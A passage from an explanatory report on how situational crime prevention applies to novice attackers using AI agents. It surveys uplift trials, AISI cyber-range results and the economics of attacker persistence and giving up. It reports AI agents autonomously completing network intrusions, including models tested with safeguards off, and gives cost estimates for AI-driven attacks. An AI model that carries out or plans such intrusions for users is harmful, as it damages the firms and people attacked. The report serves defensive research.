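# Situational Crime Prevention and Low-Skill Attackers Who Use AI Agents

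## What is situational crime prevention, and what does an intrusion consist of?

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by making a particular kind of offence harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the setting where it happens. Examples include fitting steering locks to cars and keeping two clerks in a shop at night. The approach grew out of work that began in the early 1970s in the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Ronald Clarke, one of the researchers, describes it in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (2012) as highly contentious at the time, because it did not try to change offenders' inclinations. Critics said it would only push crime somewhere else.

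Computer intrusion, or entering a computer system without permission, used to require technical knowledge or the money to pay for someone else's. AI agents have changed who can attempt it. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can issue commands, read the results and continue without a person directing each step. A low-skill attacker, someone who cannot write or adapt attack tools unaided and depends on tools made by others or by AI, can give an agent a goal and leave it to work. Criminologists have spent half a century studying what stops burglars, car thieves and shoplifters, and some of their findings may also apply to these attackers.

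### Opportunity and choice

Situational crime prevention draws on two accounts of how offences occur. The older is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979 to explain changes in crime in the United States between 1947 and 1974. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) summarises Cohen and Felson as giving less weight to poverty, inequality and unemployment than to opportunity. An offence needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. If any of these conditions is missing, that offence does not happen, whatever the offender's upbringing.

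A guardian is a person or system whose presence or watchfulness can prevent or interrupt an offence. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) points out that Felson mostly had ordinary people in mind, such as a neighbour who is at home, rather than police. In 1994 John Eck, who was studying drug markets, added the place manager, whoever runs the setting in which an offence occurs and can set its rules. Eck's examples were people like janitors and bus drivers, but landlords, hosting companies and AI providers are also place managers. Cohen and Felson judged how suitable a target was by its value, inertia (how hard the thing is to carry off, or the person to overpower), visibility and accessibility. Data has almost no inertia, though Ife and colleagues note that a very large file can still slow a thief down.

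The other account is the rational choice view, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). On this view, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, often hastily and on poor information, and offend when the reward seems worth the effort and risk. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke 2003) distinguishes two kinds of decision. Involvement decisions are about becoming ready to commit some type of crime, and they depend on a person's life and circumstances. Event decisions are about carrying out a particular crime, including which target to choose, what method to use and when to give up. Situational measures aim to change event decisions and take the offender's readiness as given. Cornish and Clarke admit that this is a simplification, but defend it as a "good-enough" theory for people who design preventive measures.

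They also describe the beginner, an unskilled, weakly motivated and easily deterred offender whom the simplification fits badly. They warn that beginners may not be the more serious or persistent offenders. This description combines lack of skill with lack of determination, which is reasonable for burglars, since someone who cannot open a lock soon gets tired of trying. But a low-skill attacker with an AI agent may be very determined.

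### Five mechanisms

By 1997 Clarke had classified 16 preventive techniques. The psychologist Richard Wortley then objected that the classification dealt only with opportunity, although settings can also motivate people to offend, through crowding, frustration or pressure from friends. Cornish and Clarke replied in a 2003 paper. They doubted that such things often turn an unwilling person into an offender, but they expanded the classification to account for them, producing a grid of 25 techniques, five under each of five mechanisms. The physical examples below come from *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page version of the grid. Four of the computing examples come from Ife and colleagues, and the login banner comes from Miró-Llinares and Moneva.

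| Mechanism | Physical example | Computing example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering locks and immobilisers | Automatic installation of software fixes |
| Raise the risk | Burglar alarms | Identity checks on money transfers |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on shop goods | Backups, which let a victim refuse to pay a ransom for locked files |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Quick removal of abusive posts |
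| Remove excuses | Roadside boards that display a driver's speed | A banner at login that warns against unauthorised access |

The most familiar way to raise effort is target hardening, which means making a target physically or technically harder to attack. The grid also puts controlling tools under raising effort, with limits on spray-paint sales to juveniles as an example. An AI provider does much the same when it closes the account of someone using its model for break-ins. Reducing rewards includes disrupting the markets where thieves sell, as well as using ink tags. Pawn shops can be monitored for stolen goods, and action can be taken against forums that trade stolen data.

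Provocations probably matter least here. A person who points an agent at several hundred strangers' computers is not reacting to anything those strangers did. Cornish and Clarke expected measures against provocation to help mainly in places like prisons, where people cannot get away from what provokes them, and with people whose readiness to offend is still provisional. Removing excuses seems more relevant, since some novices may not yet have admitted to themselves that they are committing a crime.

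Target hardening and guardianship are easy to confuse online. *Characterising Cybercriminals*, a review of research on computer offenders by Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2022), gives a lack of technical protection as its example of a missing guardian. Miró-Llinares and Moneva leave open whether antivirus software and firewalls count as guardians or simply make the target less suitable. The definition of a guardian used above settles most cases. A long password hardens a system because it blocks attackers whether or not anybody is paying attention. Software that detects two hundred failed logins in a minute and alerts someone is a guardian. An attacker may eventually get past the password by guessing repeatedly, but each guess gives the software another chance to detect the attack.

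### What blocked offenders do next

Displacement is the shift of crime to another place, time, target, method or offence after a preventive measure. Robert Barr and Ken Pease classified its forms in 1990 and included the case where a different person may commit the crime that the original offender has given up. For computer crime, Miró-Llinares and Moneva give the example of online black markets, where traders whose chat channels come under pressure can move to web forums. Ife and colleagues distinguish displacement from adaptation, in which the offender stays with the same crime and learns a way round the measure, as when the operator of a blacklisted server gives it a new address.

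The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in crime beyond the places or targets a measure covered. Burglars who hear that some houses on an estate have new alarms may not know which ones, and leave the whole estate alone. An evaluation has to count both effects, because a lock might move a burglary next door instead of preventing it, or it might protect next door as well. The two effects depend on what offenders know and on how hard it is for them to switch targets, and there is no obvious reason why either effect should be the same for a burglar on foot and for software.

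### The steps of an intrusion

Criminologists call the sequence of steps in an offence a crime script, and they write scripts out because each step is a point where someone could intervene. Ife and colleagues observe that security engineers already have one, the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into stages, including an early one for reconnaissance. This section uses a simpler script, set in a hypothetical accountancy firm with thirty staff and nobody who looks after security full time.

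The attacker first finds a system that anyone on the internet can reach, perhaps the page where the firm's staff log in from home. Scanning software checks addresses in bulk, so the attacker doesn't need to have heard of the firm. Nearly every target is now visible in Cohen and Felson's sense.

The attacker then gains entry, commonly through a weak or reused password or a known vulnerability, meaning a published software flaw, usually one with a fix that the firm has not installed. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, blocks most uses of a guessed password. Installing updates promptly closes the published flaw. Both are ordinary forms of target hardening.

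The first machine an attacker gets into seldom holds what they want, so they move through the network looking for other machines, stored passwords, accounts with wider access and the firm's backups. Internal barriers matter at this stage, and so does monitoring, because an intruder exploring the network tends to behave differently from an ordinary employee.

The attacker then works out what seems valuable and copies it. Ife and colleagues cite a study in which people using stolen email accounts searched the messages for words such as "bank" and "money" to judge what each account was worth.

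The last step is making money, which many accounts of hacking leave out. The attacker can sell the client files, sell the access itself to another criminal, or demand a ransom. Each of these involves other people, such as a buyer, the firm's managing partner, or a service that moves funds. Hijacked computers can also be rented out, and Ife and colleagues report that machines in Western countries usually rent for more than those elsewhere.

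An AI agent can take over any step of an intrusion that consists of sending commands and interpreting the results, which covers everything from the first scan to the copying of files. It can also sort the stolen files and draft the ransom demand. The person still has to choose the goal, keep access to a model whose provider may object, and collect the money. An agent's work is measured and billed in tokens, the units of text that language models process. Another hundred attempts therefore add to the bill without taking up the attacker's time. This makes persistence cheap, whether in depth, with repeated attempts on one target, or in breadth, with attempts across many.

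Unskilled attackers existed before AI agents. Ife and colleagues describe a market that sells ready-made attack software and access to already infected computers to buyers with limited technical ability. These buyers are hard to study. Edwards and colleagues recount a 2018 survey of customers of "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. The researchers wrote to 59,009 account holders and got at least partial answers from 821. When asked to rate their own skill from 1 to 10, respondents most often chose 10, and next most often 1. Ready-made software handles only the situations its author foresaw, and its buyer is stuck when something else comes up, whereas an AI agent can read the error message and try another approach.

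### From streets to networks

Criminologists applied the theory to computers long before attackers used AI agents. Newman and Clarke (2003) identified the points where e-commerce was vulnerable and applied the 16 earlier techniques to them. *The future of netcrime now* (Morris, 2004), a Home Office report, used a revised version of their model to discuss measures that a panel of experts had proposed to counter internet crime over the next two to five years.

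The best-known objection to applying routine activity theory to cyberspace came from Yar (2005), who granted that its core concepts can largely be carried over or adapted. Cohen and Felson explained how offenders and targets meet by the places and hours at which daily routines bring people into contact. Yar argued that cyberspace lacks the stable places, distances and shared order of time on which that explanation depends.

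Defenders of the theory answered that offender and target still meet online. Miró-Llinares and Moneva argue that they can do so at different times, since a fraudulent email sits in an inbox until the victim opens it. Distance also still matters to some extent. Ife and colleagues note that a page many links away is harder to find, and that hijacked computers are less active at night, when fewer people have their machines on.

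These answers defend the explanation fairly well, since computer crime does cluster in particular places and at particular hours, but they do less for prevention. In a town, distance itself helps prevent burglary, because a burglar who fails in one street must walk to the next and risk being noticed there. Ife and colleagues themselves say that cybercriminals can move their operations elsewhere at effectively no cost. If so, Yar's objection matters most for displacement, and it matters more when an AI agent moves the operation.

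Studies of computer crime victims have not settled whether routine activity theory applies to cybercrime. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested it on a sample of 9,161 people because, they wrote, neither theoretical work nor earlier studies had produced a clear answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability* also reports conflicting findings. Ife and colleagues criticise security researchers too, for using only some of the available techniques, having no system for choosing them, and paying little attention to how attackers respond once a defence is in place.

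*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) asks whether theories of crime made for humans will be enough when AI agents deal with one another. Low-skill attackers who use AI agents are a less radical case, because a person still decides to offend. But in Cornish and Clarke's terms, the person makes the involvement decision and the agent makes many of the event decisions, such as which machine to try next and whether to go on. Situational measures have worked by influencing the event decisions of offenders who did the work themselves and felt the effort and risk as they went. This leaves open whether the findings on target hardening, displacement and guardianship still predict which defences work when people with little technical skill leave the break-in to an AI agent.

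## Do AI agents give a novice persistence, skill or both?

Whether the old findings carry over depends partly on what the agent gives its user. One view is that it adds persistence but very little skill. The agent makes the same attempts a beginner would, but makes many more of them and continues after a person would have got bored. If that is right, defences that only take time to beat should lose their value, while those that take knowledge should keep it.

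Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts on a target, each with probability p of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Persistence raises n and skill raises p. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If p is zero because the attacker cannot do some necessary step, no number of attempts will succeed. The formula fits breadth well, with n as the number of targets. It fits depth less well, because an agent that spends hours on one target can learn from its failures, so its later attempts may be better than its first.

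### Novices with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on practice break-ins that involved network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half worked without AI, and half could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also sorted participants by skill to see who gained most.

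The uplift (the improvement in a person's performance from using AI) was small. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion estimates and the differences in speed were not statistically significant.

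The trial is too small to show much about subgroups, even with an 18-point difference. If novices made up half the sample, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. If about half of each group finished, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to 22 points. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful gain for novices or no gain.

Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. The trial does not separate the two, since either learning how to take the first step or feeling encouraged would help someone get further. Still, this is the most direct experimental support for the view that AI supplies persistence. RAND advises company security teams to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent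 attackers. The persistence in the trial was human, though, since people still had to work through the problem and could get tired of it.

A smaller experiment found a clearer effect. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) reports 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight attack tasks ("script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's tools without understanding them). In some attempts the novices had code written by mid-2025 language models, and in the rest they had only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, the weaker performers gained most. Those below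 the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of their gap to the top.

Results from a hacking contest go the other way. Hack The Box, a company that runs security exercises, analysed a competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges, in which people oversaw the agents. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a good deal from AI and less-skilled teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the figures are the company's own. The disagreement may still be real, because Che and colleagues had already divided their tasks into small steps. A novice with working code for a small step has an easier job than one who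 must direct an agent for three days.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model usage for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and the researchers stepped in only to get round processes that had hung. People in the trial had worked on these challenges for eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025, and almost none had solved the harder ones.

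Persistence is a poor explanation for the agent's win over the humans. RAND's $20 covered every challenge. At the price AISI reports for Opus 4.6, that buys about 24 million tokens, less than a quarter of what AISI allows for a single run on its simulated networks. The agent won because it knew how to do things that the humans did not, and it did them quickly.

Unskilled attackers used to need a more skilled programmer's code even to exploit a published flaw, and now an agent can write and run that code on request. In the formula, p has gone from zero to well above zero for any unpatched system. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many such systems very soon, if they can't already.

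The retest does not measure uplift in the way the trial did, because it had no control group and RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves. The models were also a newer generation, and an agent had replaced the chatbot, so nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed. A real novice has to install Claude Code and notice when it has stalled, which Sperisen and colleagues admit some people would find daunting, though a chatbot can help with that too. More importantly, nobody was watching the targets or responding to the attacks.

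Researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. So a novice's agent might exploit a system partly because an earlier, better attacker had already done some of the work and the owner had not cleaned up properly.

### What a token budget buys

When an agent does the work, researchers can measure how much extra effort helps. AISI does this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

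AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 at different token budgets. For a given model, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps to the average completed. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau.

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 16 on 100 million. So b is about 6, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens adds about six steps. Returns diminish quickly, but the cost is low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6.

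An AI agent lets a novice buy effort. To get from step 10 to step 16, an attacker once had to learn more or find a better hacker. With an agent, the attacker raises a spending limit and waits, which according to AISI requires no particular technical sophistication. Cornish and Clarke's offenders weigh effort against reward, and a burglar feels the effort of a burglary. Paying an $85 bill is also a cost, but it doesn't tire attackers or make them realize that they lack the skill.

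Extra tokens don't help equally with every kind of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports gains in cybersecurity, software and mathematics, but every model soon levelled off on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Breaking into computers is that kind of work, because an agent can see whether a login succeeded. The tests may slightly exaggerate this advantage. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report that the models in AISI's cyber tests received automatic feedback on whether they had completed the task, which a real intruder would not get.

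AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens a task needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, the relationship followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. An agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of expert work and billions to do a week of it. At the Opus 4.6 price, a billion tokens cost about $850, so a week of expert work might cost thousands of dollars. That is a lot of money for a bored teenager but not for someone who expects a ransom. About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking exercises were solved only by agents with at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

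An attacker can use the same budget for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state. Their comparison used software and mathematics, but an intrusion is similar, because a password found on the first machine may open the second, and a fresh attempt would lose it. This suggests that one long run is more useful than several short ones, at least once the agent is inside.

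### Where the model matters more than the budget

Using more tokens also brings limited returns. To finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 would need to complete 16 more than its average. At six steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, that would take about 46 billion tokens, or some $39,000, if the trend continues that far, which nobody has checked. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same range with 100 million tokens, and it finished in 3 of 10 runs. A few months of progress in models therefore achieved what the older model might have done only with a far larger budget.

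A 100-million-token run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking ability or because they could not sustain a long plan. Both are skills, so a novice could afford many DeepSeek runs and still get stuck at the same point.

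The table shows results on AISI's ranges as models improved. The later Mythos Preview figures and the GPT-5.5 figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and press accounts of it.

| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
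| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished in 6 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 11 completed runs |
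| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished in all 12 runs |

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the older ranges and, unlike The Last Ones, has no route planted by AISI for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's computer security authority, reviewed its design. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, a typical (median) success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

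The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the best performer on The Last Ones that summer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, yet the model never solved Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or other prompts. But the two Astra models also worked differently. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. That is hard to describe as persistence. A test by the security firm Irregular also suggests greater skill. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

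A novice cannot get these results just by buying access to the models, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI reserves the more permissive version for approved security users. Zero Energy also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they did not have to get in from outside. Thesis9 describes this as close to the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The tests are therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a network than of their ability to enter one.

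A benchmark from Fudan University in China does include entry, and the older models were much weaker there. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and on 8 simulated company networks with 156 machines. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. When the researchers gave the systems more information, such as which pages had flaws or how the network was laid out, the rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

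Those hints are roughly what an experienced operator could contribute and a novice could not. They doubled the success rate on the web tasks, so the person's skill still mattered a great deal with GPT-5.5, even though the agent did the typing. Liu and colleagues also found that results varied between repeated runs and that the systems often missed hidden parts of an application. Repetition can compensate for the variation, since a later run may succeed where an earlier one failed, but it doesn't help with pages that the agent never finds on any run.

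### Evidence from criminal forums

Laboratory tests measure what a novice could do. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked instead at what people on criminal forums had been doing with AI. They drew on CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels covering over 15 years.

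One study considered two possibilities. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person buys a packaged system that automates most of what a criminal group does. In "Vibercrime", the milder possibility, chatbots that write code make cybercrime easier to start but leave its economics much the same. The study concluded that even Vibercrime overstated what had happened so far. AI was catching on in fraud against search engines, social media bots and some romance scams, which already relied heavily on automation, but it had not noticeably lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. Skilled users used it for pasting code, checking errors and looking things up, while low-skill users found little use for it compared with ready-made scripts.

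How much AI helps a novice depends on what it is compared with. RAND's control group had no AI, and Che's novices had the internet. A beginner on a forum has a market of working tools, including ready-made scripts, and people who will explain them, so AI is bound to add less there than it would for someone with nothing. A chatbot that teaches hacking offers only knowledge, whereas Hughes and colleagues argue that learning to hack is social and that newcomers value the company and the identity as much as the knowledge.

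The study appeared in March 2026, so it cannot cover models released from April onwards. It can also contain little about the agents that solved RAND's challenges, which ran on models only a month or so old. The study is good evidence that chatbots and early coding assistants did not turn forum novices into capable intruders, but it does not show whether later agents would.

Newer data would still cover only people who post on forums. Someone who has never hacked anything and pays for an agent to do it has less reason to join a forum, because the agent answers the questions a beginner would have asked there. If agents did bring in new offenders, many of them might never appear in CrimeBB. Intrusions that victims, AI providers and security firms have documented are a better place to look for them.

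### How far the persistence view holds

The view that AI gives novices persistence rather than skill fits the chatbots of 2025 reasonably well. They helped novices start and perhaps encouraged them to continue, but rarely got them through anything difficult. The view is too simple for the agents of 2026, which also provide skill. That skill is already enough for someone who knows nothing about security to successfully attack a passive system with a known vulnerability.

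Persistence and skill are hardest to separate in how far an agent gets into a network. Using more tokens gets an agent further, at a price many novices could pay, but how much further depends on the model. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the tasks one recent model could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of expert time to about 4 hours. For the strongest models then available, the same increase lengthened them from about 2 hours to 14. A novice who switches to a better model therefore gets more skill and also gains more from the same persistence.

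Repeated attempts also help, if the target allows them. A model that finishes a range in 3 runs out of 10 would succeed at least once in three runs about 66% of the time, and in ten runs about 97%, if the runs are independent and the target stays the same. A real company may notice the first attempt and change something before the second. None of these tests includes a defender who responds this way, so they probably overstate the value of depth against a company with people watching.

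Breadth has had much less study. Nobody in these tests ran an agent against a thousand ordinary companies, which would be a crime, so the case for breadth is mostly arithmetic. If each target costs c dollars to try and a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the average cost of a break-in is c/p. At $5 a target and one success in fifty, that is $250. These numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. Breadth needs only modest skill as long as some targets are weak, and it spares the novice from having to defeat a strong one.

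AI agents seem to be weak at choosing among targets. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports on a test of agents in ten scenarios by two security companies, Wiz and Irregular. The agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a well-defined target, but were much less effective when they had to select targets and set priorities themselves. A novice is poorly equipped to make up for this weakness. However, an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into has little choosing to do beforehand, though they may later have fifty partly explored networks and no idea which is worth spending money on. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar limit in ordinary cybercrime, where the tedious work of administration and getting the money out restricts how far a business can grow.

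Building the software around the model also still takes some human skill. Anthropic, which tracks attackers who misuse its models, regards this skill as the most durable difference between higher-risk attackers and the rest. Higher-risk attackers design systems that link the stages of an attack and run them with little human input. A novice who types a goal into a ready-made agent does not have such a system. But Claude Code, a ready-made agent that runs a model in a loop with tools, was enough for RAND's challenges.

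The persistence view is therefore incomplete, because an agent gives a novice both forms of persistence and as much skill as the model they can get has. By AISI's measurements, downloadable models in the summer of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. A defence that works today because beating it takes knowledge may stop working once novices can use a model with that knowledge.

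## Which defences should weaken when an attacker's effort costs almost nothing?

Lack of knowledge is only part of what keeps novices out. Many defences work because getting past them takes more time than the prize is worth, and cheap agents change that. Well before agents could carry out break-ins, two Microsoft researchers had worked out how much ordinary people's safety depends on attackers' costs.

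### Why most weak targets went unattacked

Around 2010 some two billion people used the internet, most of them with poor security, and yet fewer than 5% a year had an account hijacked. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), set out to explain the gap. Security engineers often picture one attacker facing one defender, who is then only as safe as the weakest point in the defences. Florêncio and Herley objected that two billion people can't each have a personal attacker looking for that point. A criminal who works in bulk picks one method, tries it on a crowd, and needs the whole exercise to pay. In slightly simplified form, the expected profit is

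profit = (1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that the method works on person i, Gᵢ is what the criminal gets from that person, and C(N) is the cost of trying N people.

Their example is a customer who uses a dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers, and it can find the bank username for 1%. A criminal then gets into one account for every million tried. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. The careless customer escapes because too few others are careless in the same way to make the attack profitable.

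In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost barely rises with the number of people attacked, from attacks that take effort on each target. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 targets. Personal details might make an email 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but at those rates they were worth adding only if they cost less than $0.00002 per recipient. Attackers who put work into each target therefore had to pick rich ones, so most people never faced this kind of attack.

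Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, puts the condition more generally. Averaged over failures and successes, an attacker's gain has to exceed the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. If attacks cost nothing, a defender can't safely neglect any defence. Herley thought the cost was never quite zero and called it "the principal brake on attacker effort". If spam were free, for instance, it would crowd out all other traffic.

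*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI loosens the limit that effort places on attackers. Until now, an attacker could go deep on one target or wide across many, and language models should allow both at once. The models' mistakes matter little here, because if 10% of attempts fail over an imagined flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the takings. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* applies the same reasoning to defence. Layers of protection used to make a break-in so tedious, and therefore so expensive, that many hackers didn't bother, but models as strong as Mythos could change that.

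Unlike a spam campaign, an attack by an agent still doesn't scale in Herley's sense, because each extra target uses more tokens. At $2 an hour, $2,800 buys an hour of agent work on each of 1,400 targets, compared with 386 targets for a minimum-wage worker and 350 million for the spam campaign. The larger difference between the agent and the worker is that the agent can sometimes break into a company and the worker usually can't.

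### When does it pay to keep trying?

The model that follows is this reference's own reasoning, and its dollar values are illustrative. Suppose a target yields at a rate λ per hour, so that the average wait for success is 1/λ hours. Getting in is worth V dollars, and each hour of trying costs c dollars. An hour's work brings in λV on average, so continuing pays while

λV > c, which is the same as 1/λ < V/c.

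Let V be $300. For someone whose labour costs $20 an hour, attacking pays only on targets expected to take 15 hours or less. With an agent at $2 an hour, the limit rises to 150 hours. A target expected to take 60 hours therefore becomes worth attacking, even if its defences stay the same.

The $2 an hour is roughly what one real campaign cost. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours and that tokens cost about $50 for each success. The true hourly price may be lower, since the $50 also covers failed attempts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) recorded much higher costs of $18.21 and $59 an hour for two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent that tests systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. At $18.21 the 15-hour limit rises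 only to about 16 hours, and at $59 it falls to 5. ARTEMIS would still be a bargain for a novice who couldn't do the work themselves, but it wouldn't make effort nearly free. The predictions below therefore assume that cheap agents are good enough for the job.

Defences that rely on the attacker's effort also depend on what the target is worth. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand for hijacked computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At $2 an hour, that pays for three to five minutes of an agent's time, so cheap agents don't make every home computer worth individual attention. They matter more for a small company, whose files or lost working days may be worth hundreds of dollars to an extortionist.

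In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking an attack exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the attack's cost to its benefit. With a $300 prize, defenders have to stop 67% of attacks if each costs $100, and 97% if each costs $10.

### Giving up, and targets that never fall

If λ is constant and the attacker knows it, a target worth starting on is always worth continuing with. People give up because repeated failure persuades them that there may be nothing to find. To include this in the model, suppose half of all targets have a weakness that takes 23 hours on average to exploit, and the other half have none. After t hours without success, the chance that the target has the weakness has fallen from 1/2 to 1/(1 + e^(λt)). The attacker should stop when that chance, multiplied by λV, drops to c.

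With V at $300, a person at $20 an hour shouldn't start, because the expected return, λV, is only about $13 an hour even for a target known to be weak. An agent at $2 an hour should stop after about 39 hours without success, at a total cost of about $79. At 20 cents an hour, it should stop after about 96 hours. A tenfold cut in price therefore makes the attempt about two and a half times as long, but a sensible attacker still gives up eventually.

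The targets with no weakness have a λ of zero, so λV is also zero. They lose nothing in those 39 or 96 hours, and spending more doesn't help the attacker. But λ is zero only for a particular AI model and what it can reach from its starting point. A better model may find a weakness that an older one missed.

### Throwing the intruder out

So far the defender has done nothing but wait. Now suppose that somebody detects and removes the attacker at a rate δ per hour, so that the average time to removal is 1/δ. Success and removal are in a race, and the attacker wins it with probability

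λ/(λ + δ).

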